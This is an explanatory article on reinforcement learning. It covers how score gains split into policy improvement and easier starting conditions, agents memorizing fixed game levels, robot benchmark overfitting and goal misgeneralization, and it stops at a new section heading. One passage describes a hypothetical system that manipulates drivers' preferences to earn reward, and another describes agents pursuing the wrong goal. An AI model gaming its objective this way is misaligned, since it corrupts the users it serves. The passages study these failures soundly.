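# When training selects favorable starting conditions instead of improving the policy

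## Starting conditions, policies and how a gain divides between them

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule grades the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that actions with good grades become more frequent. Engineers train game-playing programs, robots and language models this way, and they usually report progress as a rise in average score. The score can rise because the system acts better in the situations it meets, or because the situations have become easier. The situations become easier when the training process or a researcher starts to favor simpler questions, easier game levels or luckier random numbers. Users with ordinary problems benefit only if the system acts better.

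### Policies, starts and seeds

In a simple example, a simulated robot must reach the exit of a maze within a hundred steps. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks the robot's next move from its current situation. The reward is 1 if the robot reaches the exit in time and 0 otherwise. An episode is one run, from the robot's placement in a maze until it reaches the exit or takes its hundredth step. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy from one starting condition. The starting condition is everything fixed before the policy acts, which here means the maze's layout, the robot's starting square and the positions of any moving obstacles. For a language model, the starting condition is the prompt, including any hints in it, and a rollout is one complete answer. The start distribution describes how often each starting condition occurs in training or in a test.

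Standard theory separates the policy from the initial-state distribution. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, define a problem by its states, its actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, its rewards and its initial-state distribution. The learner searches for a policy that maximizes the expected total reward per episode, usually with later rewards discounted. In the maze, the only reward comes at the end, so without discounting the expected total is the probability of reaching the exit.

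The word "seed" has two meanings, one on each side of this division. In general, a seed is the initial number from which a computer generates a sequence of random-looking numbers, and the same seed always yields the same sequence. An environment seed determines which maze or course of chance events a simulator generates, so changing it can put the same policy in a different maze. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of Procgen, a widely used collection of computer-generated video games, in which the seed completely determines the level. Researchers normally train on a fixed set of 200 Procgen levels, then test on the full distribution, the survey explains. A training seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the network's initial weights and the order of the data, so changing it produces a different policy.

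The survey counts only some random numbers as part of the starting condition. Where an environment merely contains chance, the survey assumes that a new seed is drawn each time. That assumption fails if a learner or a researcher can choose the seed.

### An objective with two arguments

Write s for a starting condition, d(s) for its probability under the start distribution d, and V(π, s) for the reward that policy π earns on average from s. The average score is then

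J(π, d) = Σ d(s) · V(π, s),

where the sum runs over all starting conditions. If the reward can only be 1 or 0, V(π, s) is the pass rate, the share of rollouts from s that succeed. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CurveRL*, write the objective of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in this form, as a pass rate averaged over prompts. RLVR trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check.

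If the policy's expected reward from s increases by δ, J rises by d(s) · δ. Moving probability ε from a hard start s to an easier start s′ also raises J, by ε · [V(π, s′) − V(π, s)], without changing the policy. Because J is linear in d, an optimizer that could choose d freely and left the policy unchanged would put all the probability on the single start with the highest expected reward. If a robot could reliably solve only one of a thousand mazes, the optimizer would always start it in that maze, and it would score 1.0.

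For most of the field's history, the environment supplied the starting conditions and the learner could not choose them. Sun and colleagues regard direct control over the prompt distribution as a distinctive feature of RLVR, because the trainer decides which prompts to sample and how heavily to weight each one. They also show that weighting a prompt's contribution changes the direction of learning in the same way as changing the probability of sampling it. Some algorithms apply such weights automatically. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR method, samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In an idealized version, GRPO gives a prompt with pass rate p the weight 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 for a prompt that the model solves half the time and about 3.3 for one that it solves 10% or 90% of the time. The effective start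 distribution of a training run can therefore differ from the list of prompts in its data set, even if nobody meant to select anything. These weights inflate a reported score only when the average is calculated over the reweighted mix of prompts.

### Splitting a gain exactly

Suppose an old policy π₀ meets the start distribution d₀, and a new policy π₁ meets d₁. Abbreviate V(π₀, s) to V₀(s) and V(π₁, s) to V₁(s). The gain is Σ d₁(s)V₁(s) − Σ d₀(s)V₀(s). Replacing d₁ by d₀ plus its change, and V₁ by V₀ plus its change, and multiplying out, leaves three sums:

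- policy effect: Σ d₀(s) · [V₁(s) − V₀(s)]
- start effect: Σ [d₁(s) − d₀(s)] · V₀(s)
- interaction: Σ [d₁(s) − d₀(s)] · [V₁(s) − V₀(s)]

The gain is exactly the sum of a policy effect, a start effect and an interaction, however large the changes. The policy effect is the gain from changing the policy while keeping the old start distribution, and the start effect is the gain from changing the start distribution while keeping the old policy. The interaction is positive when the starts that became more common are also those on which the policy improved most.

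Suppose a language model solves 80% of easy prompts and 20% of hard ones, so it scores 0.50 on a test with equal numbers of each. After further training, it solves 85% of the easy prompts and still 20% of the hard ones. It then scores 0.72 on a new test in which 80% of the prompts are easy. The headline gain would be 0.22. Scoring both policies on both tests shows where that gain came from.

| | Half easy, half hard | 80% easy, 20% hard |
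|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.500 | 0.680 |
| New policy | 0.525 | 0.720 |

The policy effect is 0.525 − 0.500 = 0.025. The start effect is 0.680 − 0.500 = 0.180, more than four fifths of the total gain. The pass rate rose by 5 percentage points on easy prompts and did not change on hard ones. The share of easy prompts also rose by 30 percentage points, so the interaction accounts for the remaining 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015.

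Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, trace this arithmetic to a 1955 paper by the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa. Kitagawa wanted to know how much of the difference between two groups' death rates came from their composition by age, sex and race, and how much from different death rates among people of the same age, sex and race. Her paper offered a version with three components, which states the interaction separately, and one with two, which divides the interaction between the two components by averaging. On the prompts above, the averaged version gives 0.0325 to the policy and 0.1875 to the starts. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder independently published a regression method with the same purpose for differences in wages, and the literature now often joins all three names. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that the methods coincide only under narrow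 conditions, chiefly a two-valued outcome and categorical explanatory variables. The prompt example meets both, because each prompt is either solved or unsolved and either easy or hard. Kitagawa's method needs only rates and proportions, not individual records, so a reader can apply it to any evaluation that publishes pass rates by category and the share of cases in each category.

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) still uses the three-part form, dividing changes in aggregate exposure to generative AI into reallocation, redesign and an interaction of the two.

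A split into only two parts depends on which side serves as the reference. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) found that this choice can reverse the conclusion. They compared hospital deaths among men and women in intensive care, using patients whose heart rate on admission was raised but not extreme. With women as the reference, differences in the patients' condition on admission added 0.021 to men's mortality relative to women's. With men as the reference, the same differences lowered it by 0.007, although this second figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Across 139 subsets of the data, at least one component changed sign in 27 subsets under linear regression and in 76 under TabPFN, a pretrained neural network. Only 2 of the 27 reversals and 19 of the 76 were significant at the 5% level. Quintero and colleagues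 advise analysts to report the split in both directions.

Policies can produce the same reversal. Suppose that the old policy solves 80% of short prompts and 20% of long ones, that the new policy solves 50% and 70%, and that the share of short prompts rises from 50% to 80%. The score rises from 0.50 to 0.54. The new policy is better than the old one by 0.10 on the old mix of prompts but worse by 0.14 on the new mix. The difference between these two results is the interaction term, −0.24. An analyst who added it to one of the other two terms without saying so could report that the policy had improved or that it had got worse, depending on which term they chose.

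### Why the target distribution decides

In the hospital comparison, Quintero and colleagues see no reason to prefer one reference to the other. A claim that training improved a policy is easier to settle, because it is a claim about some particular use. The target distribution is the start distribution to which the claim refers, normally that of real use. If τ(s) is the probability of start s in that use, the policy effect that matters is

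Σ τ(s) · [V₁(s) − V₀(s)].

It may differ from the policy effect on either test. In the example with easy and hard prompts, the gain from the new model is 0.025 for users who send equal numbers of each, 0.04 for users who send 80% easy prompts, and zero for users who send only hard ones.

A fixed test can still be misleading if its mazes don't represent the target distribution. If the maze robot trains on 200 mazes and memorizes a sequence of moves for each, its success rate might rise from 0.50 to 0.95 on those mazes and stay at 0.50 on all others. The start distribution has not changed, so the start effect and the interaction are both zero, and a split computed on the training mazes gives a policy effect of 0.45. That improvement is real, but it is limited to those 200 mazes. If the simulator can produce a million mazes, all equally likely, the gain on the target distribution is only 0.45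 × 200/1,000,000, or 0.00009.

Comparing policies on a common distribution also requires scores for both policies on the same starts. The same requirement arises in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023), which examines why a fixed prediction model's accuracy falls when it moves from its training population to another. The new population may contain different kinds of people, or the same kinds of people may behave differently. Behavior can be compared only among kinds of people present in both populations, so the method uses a shared distribution that gives most weight to cases common in both. It measures how error changes from the training population to the shared distribution, then when behavior switches from the old population's to the new one's on that distribution, and finally from the shared distribution to the target population.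 Each step begins where the previous one ended, so the three changes add up to the total increase in error.

Cai and colleagues tried the method on a model that uses census records to predict whether a person has a job. They trained it only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population, where its error rate was about 17 percentage points higher. The method attributed 17.21 points of the increase to people who were rare or absent in the training data, 0.23 to a greater share of difficult cases among familiar kinds of people, and −0.01 to changed behavior. In a milder case, where the training data merely contained too many young people, the figures were 5.15, 2.03 and 0.27. Reweighting the existing records was enough in the milder case and raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%, but the extreme case required new data about older people.

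The same algebra applies to agents if the old and new policies replace the old and new behavior. The limitation that Cai and colleagues state also applies, so the split is not valid when the two distributions have no cases in common. In a simulator, a simple solution is often to run the old policy on the new starts, though estimating the four scores from a limited number of runs has its own difficulties. If the old policy no longer exists, or if nobody recorded which starts it faced, it is unknown how the rise from 0.50 to 0.72 divides between starts and policy.

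### Three ways to gain without a better policy

Wang and colleagues split the gap between a policy's training score and its expected score in testing into two parts. External error comes from shifts in the environment's distribution between training and testing, including the distribution of initial states. Intrinsic error comes from training on a finite number of episodes, and it appears even when the distribution stays the same. Selection after the fact is a third possible source of a gap, and it doesn't require any change in the policy or the distribution.

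A change in the start distribution is the easiest of these to demonstrate, because the experimenter can leave the policy unchanged. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) gave 2,000 competition mathematics problems to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model, and selected the 147 that it failed in all 64 attempts. They then added a growing part of a stronger model's step-by-step solution to each prompt as a hint, and measured pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight attempts succeeds.

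| Share of the solution given as a hint | None | 25% | 50% | 75% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@8 | 2.2% | 34.0% | 53.6% | 72.3% | 85.4% |

No training took place between these measurements, so the entire 83-point rise is start effect. During training, the start effect mixes with real learning. Zhu and Han warn that under a curriculum (a rule that decides which tasks a learner trains on and when), the training reward follows the difficulty of the chosen prompts and does not measure what the model can do at test time.

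A policy can also fit a fixed sample of starts, as the robot with 200 memorized mazes did. The mathematics in Wang and colleagues' paper shows why sample size is a poor guarantee against this. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the choice of policy doesn't depend on the episodes, then with probability 1 − δ the policy's average reward over n episodes lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of its true expected reward. For 100 episodes and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.14. Training breaks the second condition because it uses the episodes to choose the policy. A bound that holds for all M candidate policies at once replaces 2/δ with 2M/δ, and with a million candidates the margin grows to 0.30. A neural network has no finite list of candidates, so Wang and colleagues use bounds that depend on how smoothly the environment, the rewards and the policy respond to small changes.

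Whether a case counts as a shifted distribution or a fitted sample depends partly on how it is described. Wang and colleagues classify experiments with different numbers of game levels in training and testing mostly under external error, even though one generator produced all the levels. The training levels could just as naturally be called a sample from that generator. This description is more useful for a claim about the generator's whole output, because it implies measuring the policy on levels it has not encountered.

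In the remaining case, only the reported result changes. A researcher repeats a training run or a test under many seeds and keeps the best result, which overstates the typical one by more as the number of seeds grows. This error is in the measured scores used to compute the three terms of the split, rather than in the terms themselves, and a fresh draw removes it on average. Some training seeds do produce better policies, and the selected run may have used one of them, but its winning score is still a biased measure of how good its policy is. The hint experiment contains a small example of the reverse, in which the filter selected for some bad luck as well as difficulty. Zhu and Han had chosen the 147 problems because the model failed all 64 attempts at each, yet new attempts without any hint yielded a pass@8 of 2.2%. As they note, the model's chance of success on these problems was small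 but not zero.

### When selecting starts is legitimate

Selecting starting conditions is a legitimate training aid if improvement is measured on the target distribution, without the selection. It can help because a learner that fails at everything has no successes to reinforce. In GRPO, for example, the learning signal comes from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so a prompt on which every answer fails yields almost no signal.

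Zhu and Han separate the two in their notation, with one objective that averages over prompts with whatever hints the curriculum supplies and another that averages over prompts without hints. Training with hints may improve unaided performance, leave it unchanged, or harm it if the model comes to depend on the hints. Their curriculum therefore withdraws hints as the model succeeds with fewer. After training on 128 of the problems it had failed to solve, the model averaged 47.3% on nine benchmarks, against 36.8% before training and 44.3% after ordinary GRPO on all 2,000 problems. The benchmarks were run without hints, so the gain cannot be a start effect of the hints.

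*ACTOR-CURATOR* (Gu, Light and colleagues, 2026) builds the same separation into the selector's objective. A second neural network, the curator, chooses the problems on which a language model trains. Its objective is the sum of the model's improvements from one step to the next, each defined under a fixed evaluation distribution that the curator cannot alter. To estimate an improvement, Gu and colleagues compare rewards on a problem with the previous version's expected reward on the same problem, and they correct for how often the curator selects it. The curator therefore gets no credit for choosing a problem just because it is easy, whereas using the model's raw training reward as the objective would encourage it to choose easy problems.

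Selection is also legitimate when the same selection will be available in deployment. Many recent robot controllers are generative models that refine a vector of random noise into a movement. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) leaves the network unchanged and searches for one constant noise vector that earns a high reward. In one task, a robot must reach a finish line past three levels of obstacles, and 300 constant vectors produced a broad range of routes to choose from. *LoRN* (2026) replaces the constant with a small trained component that steers the noise. Across ten model-task pairs, steering the noise behind the models' video predictions raised average success by 26.2 percentage points over the unsteered policy. The approach also transferred from simulation to a physical robot without training on the hardware.

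The gain from choosing the noise vector is a start effect if the policy is the frozen network alone, since the noise is then part of the starting condition, and a policy effect if the policy also includes the device that sets the noise. The formula cannot decide between these descriptions. The robot's owner does not need it to, because the noise arises inside the controller and the owner can set it in the field just as the experimenter did in the laboratory. The owner cannot control the position of the obstacles in the same way, and so cannot reproduce the score of a controller tested only with conveniently placed ones. Even a noise vector has to be tested on layouts that were not used to choose it, because it may have scored best of the 300 simply by luck.

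Some selections are not legitimate even if the system can still make them after deployment. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) count the choice of training environment, alongside the reward, as part of specifying a task. They describe a hypothetical system that is rewarded for satisfying drivers. It can give useful directions or nudge drivers toward destinations that are easier to reach. Both earn a high reward, and both remain possible after deployment. Krakovna and colleagues treat the nudging as tampering with the objective, because it changes the preferences the system was meant to serve. In the terms used here, the system has moved the start distribution, and the target consists of the journeys drivers would have wanted without its influence. A selection that will be available in use is thus legitimate only if it leaves the user's task unchanged. Fixing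 a robot's internal noise meets this condition, unlike talking a driver out of a difficult journey.

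## Memorizing a fixed set of levels, seeds and layouts

The robot in the earlier example raised its score by memorizing 200 mazes, although the start distribution never changed. Real agents can also memorize levels whenever training reuses a limited set of them, and this is easiest when the set contains only one level.

### Replaying one sequence of moves

The Atari 2600 games console had no source of random numbers, and neither, originally, did the Arcade Learning Environment, the software researchers use to train agents on its games. As *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) explains, each game began in the same state, and the same sequence of joystick moves always had the same result. A program could therefore earn a high score by finding one good sequence and replaying it, without looking at the screen.

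The paper demonstrates this with a deliberately simple algorithm called the Brute, which records the sequences of moves it has tried in a tree. Because nothing in the games is random, trying a sequence once shows exactly how many points it scores. The Brute follows the best sequence found so far and occasionally makes a random move in search of a better one. After 50 million frames it averaged 6,909 points in *Asterix*, about twice the score of DQN, an influential neural-network method. It also doubled DQN's score in *Space Invaders*, though it did much worse in the other three games. In an earlier comparison under different rules, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

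The researchers then repeated the experiment, including the training, with "sticky actions", where the software ignores the agent's new move with probability 0.25 at each step and repeats the previous one. A fixed sequence cannot correct for a late move the way a player watching the screen can. If the sequence has 20 changes of move, the chance that all 20 happen on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

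| Average score | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

DQN's scores barely changed, so the games had not become much harder for an agent that responds to the screen. The Brute lost around 90% of its score because its method depended on exact repetition. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for these experiments, made sticky actions the default. Sticky actions usually lowered scores somewhat in its tests, but the stronger of two learning methods still scored higher.

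Another option is to vary only the start, for example by letting the game run for a random number of steps before the agent takes over. This prevents a single memorized sequence from working, but the rest of the game stays deterministic, so an agent can still exploit a bug that requires perfectly timed moves. Sticky actions are also limited, because the agent still plays the same level every time. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) object in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* that such methods only superficially address the problem, since agents keep encountering nearly identical states.

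### CoinRun and Procgen

An agent that trains on several hundred levels can learn to recognize each level and repeat what worked there before, even though it cannot rely on one sequence of actions for all of them. Reinforcement learning strengthens any link between what the agent saw and what it did before a success, including links to accidental details such as the background. On a new level, the same details appear in other combinations and prompt the wrong moves.

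In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues measured how many training levels it takes to overcome this memorization. They built CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the far left and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward, and a seed completely determines each level. Eight agents trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, while a ninth received a new random level in every episode, about two million in all. Each agent then played unseen levels from the same generator with no further training. The researchers ran the whole experiment five times with fresh training sets.

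Agents overfitted substantially when they trained on fewer than 4,000 levels, and the gap between their training and test scores was still noticeable at 16,000. The agent with unlimited levels did best on the test. All nine agents trained for 256 million time steps, so the difference came from the variety of levels.

Cobbe and colleagues also tried to narrow the gap with only 500 levels. Larger networks helped, as did standard remedies such as penalizing large weights or masking random patches of the image. Making the agent's behavior more random helped more than any of these remedies, whether the researchers replaced some moves with random ones or rewarded the agent for varying its moves. However, these runs also lasted twice as long. The result fits the Atari experiment, since random moves make a memorized route unreliable.

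Procgen extended the test to 16 games, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents strongly overfitted small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. The standard protocol trains an agent on 500 levels, normally for 200 million time steps, and tests it on the full distribution. Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 because generalization begins to appear at around that size. The 200-level sets mentioned earlier belong to a version with easier games that needs less compute.

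The Procgen researchers reproduced the old Atari arrangement in their own benchmark. Every episode began on the same first level, and the agent advanced through a fixed sequence until it failed, rarely getting past the twentieth level. In most games the agents became competent on the first several levels, and their training curves suggested steady progress. Shuffling the sequence showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games' levels in general.

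### Why reusing levels rewards recognition

Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020) explain mathematically why training pushes agents toward memorizing levels in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. In the game as designed, what happens next depends on the current state, the agent's action and chance, so a player on a new level cannot know whether an enemy is waiting just off the screen. On a reused level nothing is left to chance, because the same actions always lead to the same enemy. An agent that trains on a finite set of levels is therefore uncertain only about which level it is playing.

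Everything the agent has seen so far helps it work out which level it is in. The background may rule out most of the levels, and perhaps only one level has two enemies before the first platform. Once the agent has identified the level, it can take a running jump without checking where it will land. Bertran and colleagues compare this to speed-running, in which people finish a familiar video game as fast as possible from memory. A cautious policy suits unfamiliar levels better, but it gets less reward on the training set.

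The clues are also hard to remove. In a game that shows only part of the level, the agent needs a memory of past screens to work out what it cannot see, and it can also use that memory to identify the level.

Their simplest example is a slot machine with several levers. Suppose there are ten levers, and one pays out on 60% of pulls while the other nine pay out on 20%. The best general policy always pulls the good lever and wins 60% of the time. Now fix the environment seed, so that any given sequence of pulls always produces the same payouts. At each pull, the probability that at least one lever would pay out is 1 − 0.4 × 0.8⁹, or about 95%, so an agent that has memorized the payouts can win about 95% of the time. On a new seed, the same memorized sequence would win only about 31% of the time, roughly half as often as the general policy, assuming the agent had chosen at random among the levers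 that would pay out on the original seed.

Fixing the seed has turned luck into a fact that the agent can learn. Drawing a new seed for every episode would prevent this.

Bertran and colleagues also bound the damage. If a policy's expected total reward always lies in a range of width C, and the agent trains on n independently drawn levels, the expected gap between its value on those levels and its value on the whole game is at most

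√(2C² · I / n).

Here I is the mutual information between the training levels and the policy, which measures how much one can learn from the policy about which levels it trained on. If I stays the same, quadrupling the number of levels halves the bound. If the policy contained no information about which levels it trained on, the expected gap would be zero, no matter how few levels there were.

To reduce that trace, they divide 500 CoinRun levels into ten groups and train a separate policy for each group on top of a shared network. They then play the game with the average of the ten policies, so a trick that works in only one group has little influence. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only reward, so dividing the average score by 10 gives the success rate.

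| CoinRun agent | The 500 training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the 500 | 97.4% | 74.7% |
| Average of ten policies | 95.4% | 82.3% |
| Training on unlimited levels | 91.4% | 90.5% |

The agent with unlimited levels did 6 percentage points worse than the ordinary one on the 500 levels and 16 points better on other levels. It was also more cautious, taking 4.65 frames longer on average in successful runs through those 500 levels, although the difference varied widely from level to level. Episodes in this game last 45 to 50 frames.

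The theory describes the best possible policy for a set of levels, which a real training run may not find. In many Procgen games, training scores rose once the set of levels grew past a certain size. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger set contains a natural progression from easy to hard levels, from which agents learn skills that transfer between levels. With enough training levels, agents that learn general skills can therefore outscore agents that memorize, even on the training levels.

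### Robots and rearranged tables

Robots that learn from demonstrations can fail in the same way, even though no reward is involved. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers commonly compare these models on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 40 household tasks and 50 human demonstrations of each. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO uses the same tasks for training and testing, with identical instructions, objects and surroundings. The objects' starting positions differ between the two, but so slightly that a person can barely see the difference.

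LIBERO-PRO changes one part of a task at a time. It can alter the color, texture or size of the objects, move them, reword the instruction, ask for a different task, or change the background and lighting. Zhou and colleagues tested three models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, all of which scored above 90% on the original benchmark. Under some changes, success fell as low as 0.0%. In one group of tasks with moved objects, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, while π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time.

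The robots' movements suggest why. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still reached for its usual place and closed its gripper on air. When they put a can of alphabet soup there, the robot picked up the soup. When they moved an object by more than 0.2 simulator units, OpenVLA and π0 always failed, and π0.5 always failed beyond about 0.4. The models also carried out the usual task when the instruction was a string of random letters, but this is weaker evidence because a meaningless instruction has no correct response and the usual task is a reasonable guess.

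A second benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, keeps the tasks but varies the camera angle, the robot's initial pose, the instruction wording, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise and the layout across 10,030 test cases. Older models did badly here too. *PAIR* (Feng, Sun and Li, 2026) lists OpenVLA at 15.6% and VLA-Adapter, which scored 97.3% on the original LIBERO, at 59.1%. The best recent models have nearly closed this gap. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.6% for its own model, against 99.4% on LIBERO, with at least 90% on each of the seven kinds of change.

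LIBERO-PRO remains much harder. The table gives success rates for several models. One of them is Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight reasoning model that Tang, Zhang and colleagues trained on LIBERO by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations, in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026).

| Model | Original LIBERO | Restyled objects | Reworded instruction | Moved objects | New task |
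|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 97.6% | 71.5% | 80.3% | 0.2% | 14.4% |
| X-VLA | 98.1% | 79.0% | 96.8% | 0.8% | 6.8% |
| π0.5, from Liang and colleagues | 96.9% | 85.4% | 95.5% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| π0.5, from Tang and colleagues | 96.9% | 96.0% | 95.8% | 20.8% | 0.75% |
| CogACT2 | 99.4% | 87.7% | 98.9% | 32.7% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 74.4% | 60.2% | 73.3% | 57.5% | 57.4% |

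The two sets of figures for π0.5 differ sharply on new tasks. Tang and colleagues averaged results from the first version of the LIBERO-PRO paper instead of running π0.5 themselves. Liang and colleagues compared models using a mix of published results and new evaluations. Both figures are far below 96.9%, but the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

An overall average would hide most of these differences. CogACT2 and the trained Qwen model have similar averages over the four changes, 63.2% and 62.1%, but CogACT2 scores near-perfectly on two changes and succeeds about one time in three on the other two. Its 98.9% for reworded instructions may not show much understanding of language. Zhou and colleagues call such robustness illusory, because a model that ignores its instruction will do equally well however the instruction is worded.

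Benchmarks also differ in how they change the layout. According to *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026), LIBERO-Plus shifts the target and adds distracting objects, whereas LIBERO-PRO swaps the positions of objects. After a swap, a robot that reaches for the memorized spot finds the wrong object there. Robustness to one kind of change doesn't guarantee robustness to another. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 96.2% of LIBERO-Plus cases when the initial pose changed, but only 58.4% when the layout changed. The trained Qwen model has roughly the opposite weakness. It handles swapped objects fairly well but loses 36.5 points when the initial pose changes.

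### Memorized starts or a harder test?

When an unchanged policy scores lower on a new test, the drop is by definition a start effect, whatever its cause. Scores would also drop if the rearranged objects were harder to reach, in which case even a robot with perfect understanding would do worse.

One way to check whether the new scenes are intrinsically hard is to retrain the model on similar scenes. If they are, retraining should help only a little. RoboTwin 2.0, another simulated benchmark, has both tidy scenes and versions with random clutter, textures, lighting and table heights. In the results that Liang and colleagues collected, Fast-WAM trained only on tidy scenes and succeeded in 77.8% of tidy tests but 1.9% of randomized ones. When randomized demonstrations were added to its training, it reached 91.8% on the randomized tests. The second training set had eleven times as many demonstrations,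 so some of the gain may come from quantity, but the model's score rose by only 14 points on tidy scenes, compared with 90 on randomized ones. The randomized scenes were therefore well within the model's abilities, and training only on tidy scenes had not prepared it for them.

The effect is smaller on LIBERO-Plus. *MemoryVLA++* (2026) reports 73.1% for a model trained on the original LIBERO and 82.7% for one trained for the same number of steps on data that included altered scenes. Both figures are the best of several evaluations during training, so they are probably a little high. The remaining failures could reflect real difficulty or weaknesses that more varied data would not fix.

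Another check is to compare the policy with one that learned differently on the same test, as with DQN and the Brute. The trained Qwen model practiced on the same LIBERO tasks as π0.5. When objects traded places, it kept 77% of its original success rate, while π0.5 kept between 21% and 29%, depending on the source. If the rearranged scenes were merely harder, both should have suffered similarly. The comparison is imperfect because the Qwen model is much larger and reasons at length before each move, and what is hard for one system may be easy for another. Still, this result and the robot that grasped at an absent bottle make memorization the better explanation for most of the loss on moved objects.

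A policy that has memorized layouts can fail even when it knows an object's new position. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a system that received the correct object locations from the simulator. It succeeded in only 69.7% of LIBERO-Plus cases, and the paper attributes part of the shortfall to movements that adapted poorly to unfamiliar placements.

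LIBERO-PRO tests new tasks in the same familiar scene, and Tang and colleagues observe that π0.5 tends to perform the task it learned there. Training on varied scenes may not be enough to correct this. Liang and colleagues built a test that gives the robot different instructions in exactly the same scene, and ran it on nine models whose training had included randomized scenes. On one task, stacking three colored blocks in a stated order, success ranged from 5.8% to 14.2%. A robot that stacked perfectly but picked one of the six possible orders at random would have succeeded about 17% of the time.

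### The coin at the end of the level

More levels do not help if they all share the same accidental regularity. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, whatever the seed. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They could still cross the level competently, but they pursued a different goal from the one they had been rewarded for in training. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization.

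The training score could not have prevented it. Suppose one policy seeks the coin, another goes right, and both are equally skilled. They earn the same reward on every training level s, so V(coin, s) = V(right, s), and their average scores J are equal for any start distribution over those levels. The reward therefore gives the learner no reason to prefer either policy, and which one emerges depends on which the network and the algorithm learn more easily. A Procgen-style test on unseen levels would not reveal the difference either, because the generator also puts the coin at the far right in those levels.

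Counting collected coins can also overstate how well an agent has learned to seek them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, an agent trained on 100,000 ordinary levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of cases. A baseline that only moved and jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

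A little variety of the right kind has a large effect. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. If an agent that simply goes right finds about 59% of those coins, it misses a reward in only 0.8% of its training levels (41% of 2%). A researcher would hardly notice that loss in the average score, yet a similar difference was enough to change what the agents learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents also learned to find coins anywhere when the training coins were spread over the rightmost fifth of the level. A curriculum can search for levels where going right and reaching the coin conflict, instead of leaving them to chance.

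Some tasks require more variety than others. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in a maze game where it was always in the upper right corner, and the agents later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

It is also hard to tell exactly which goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, since it always stood next to the coin. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agents kept going through it in all 114 trials, which suggests they had learned to go right. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

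Goal misgeneralization is different from replaying a fixed route. In a small grid world, Langosco and colleagues compared observed paths with those expected from a goal-seeking agent and from an arbitrary rule. They calculated a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed for an agent that went to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for one that had memorized a route and got stuck when its own starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so it is not a practical test for a robot or a language model.

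The LIBERO failures seem to include both kinds. A robot that closes its gripper on air appears to be repeating a movement, whereas one that competently performs the old task after a new instruction looks more like the CoinRun agent. Langosco and colleagues consider the second kind of failure potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incapable one causes only accidents. Their experiments show that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. Because these agents could do nothing worse than miss a coin or a piece of cheese, the claim about danger is an argument about more capable systems.

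## Choosing where an episode or a generation starts

The game-playing agents in the previous section normally started each level at the beginning. In a simulator, a trainer can also place an agent partway through a task, close to the coin or the exit. The agent immediately succeeds more often, which is a start effect. It also has more successes to learn from, which may improve the policy.

### Starting close to success

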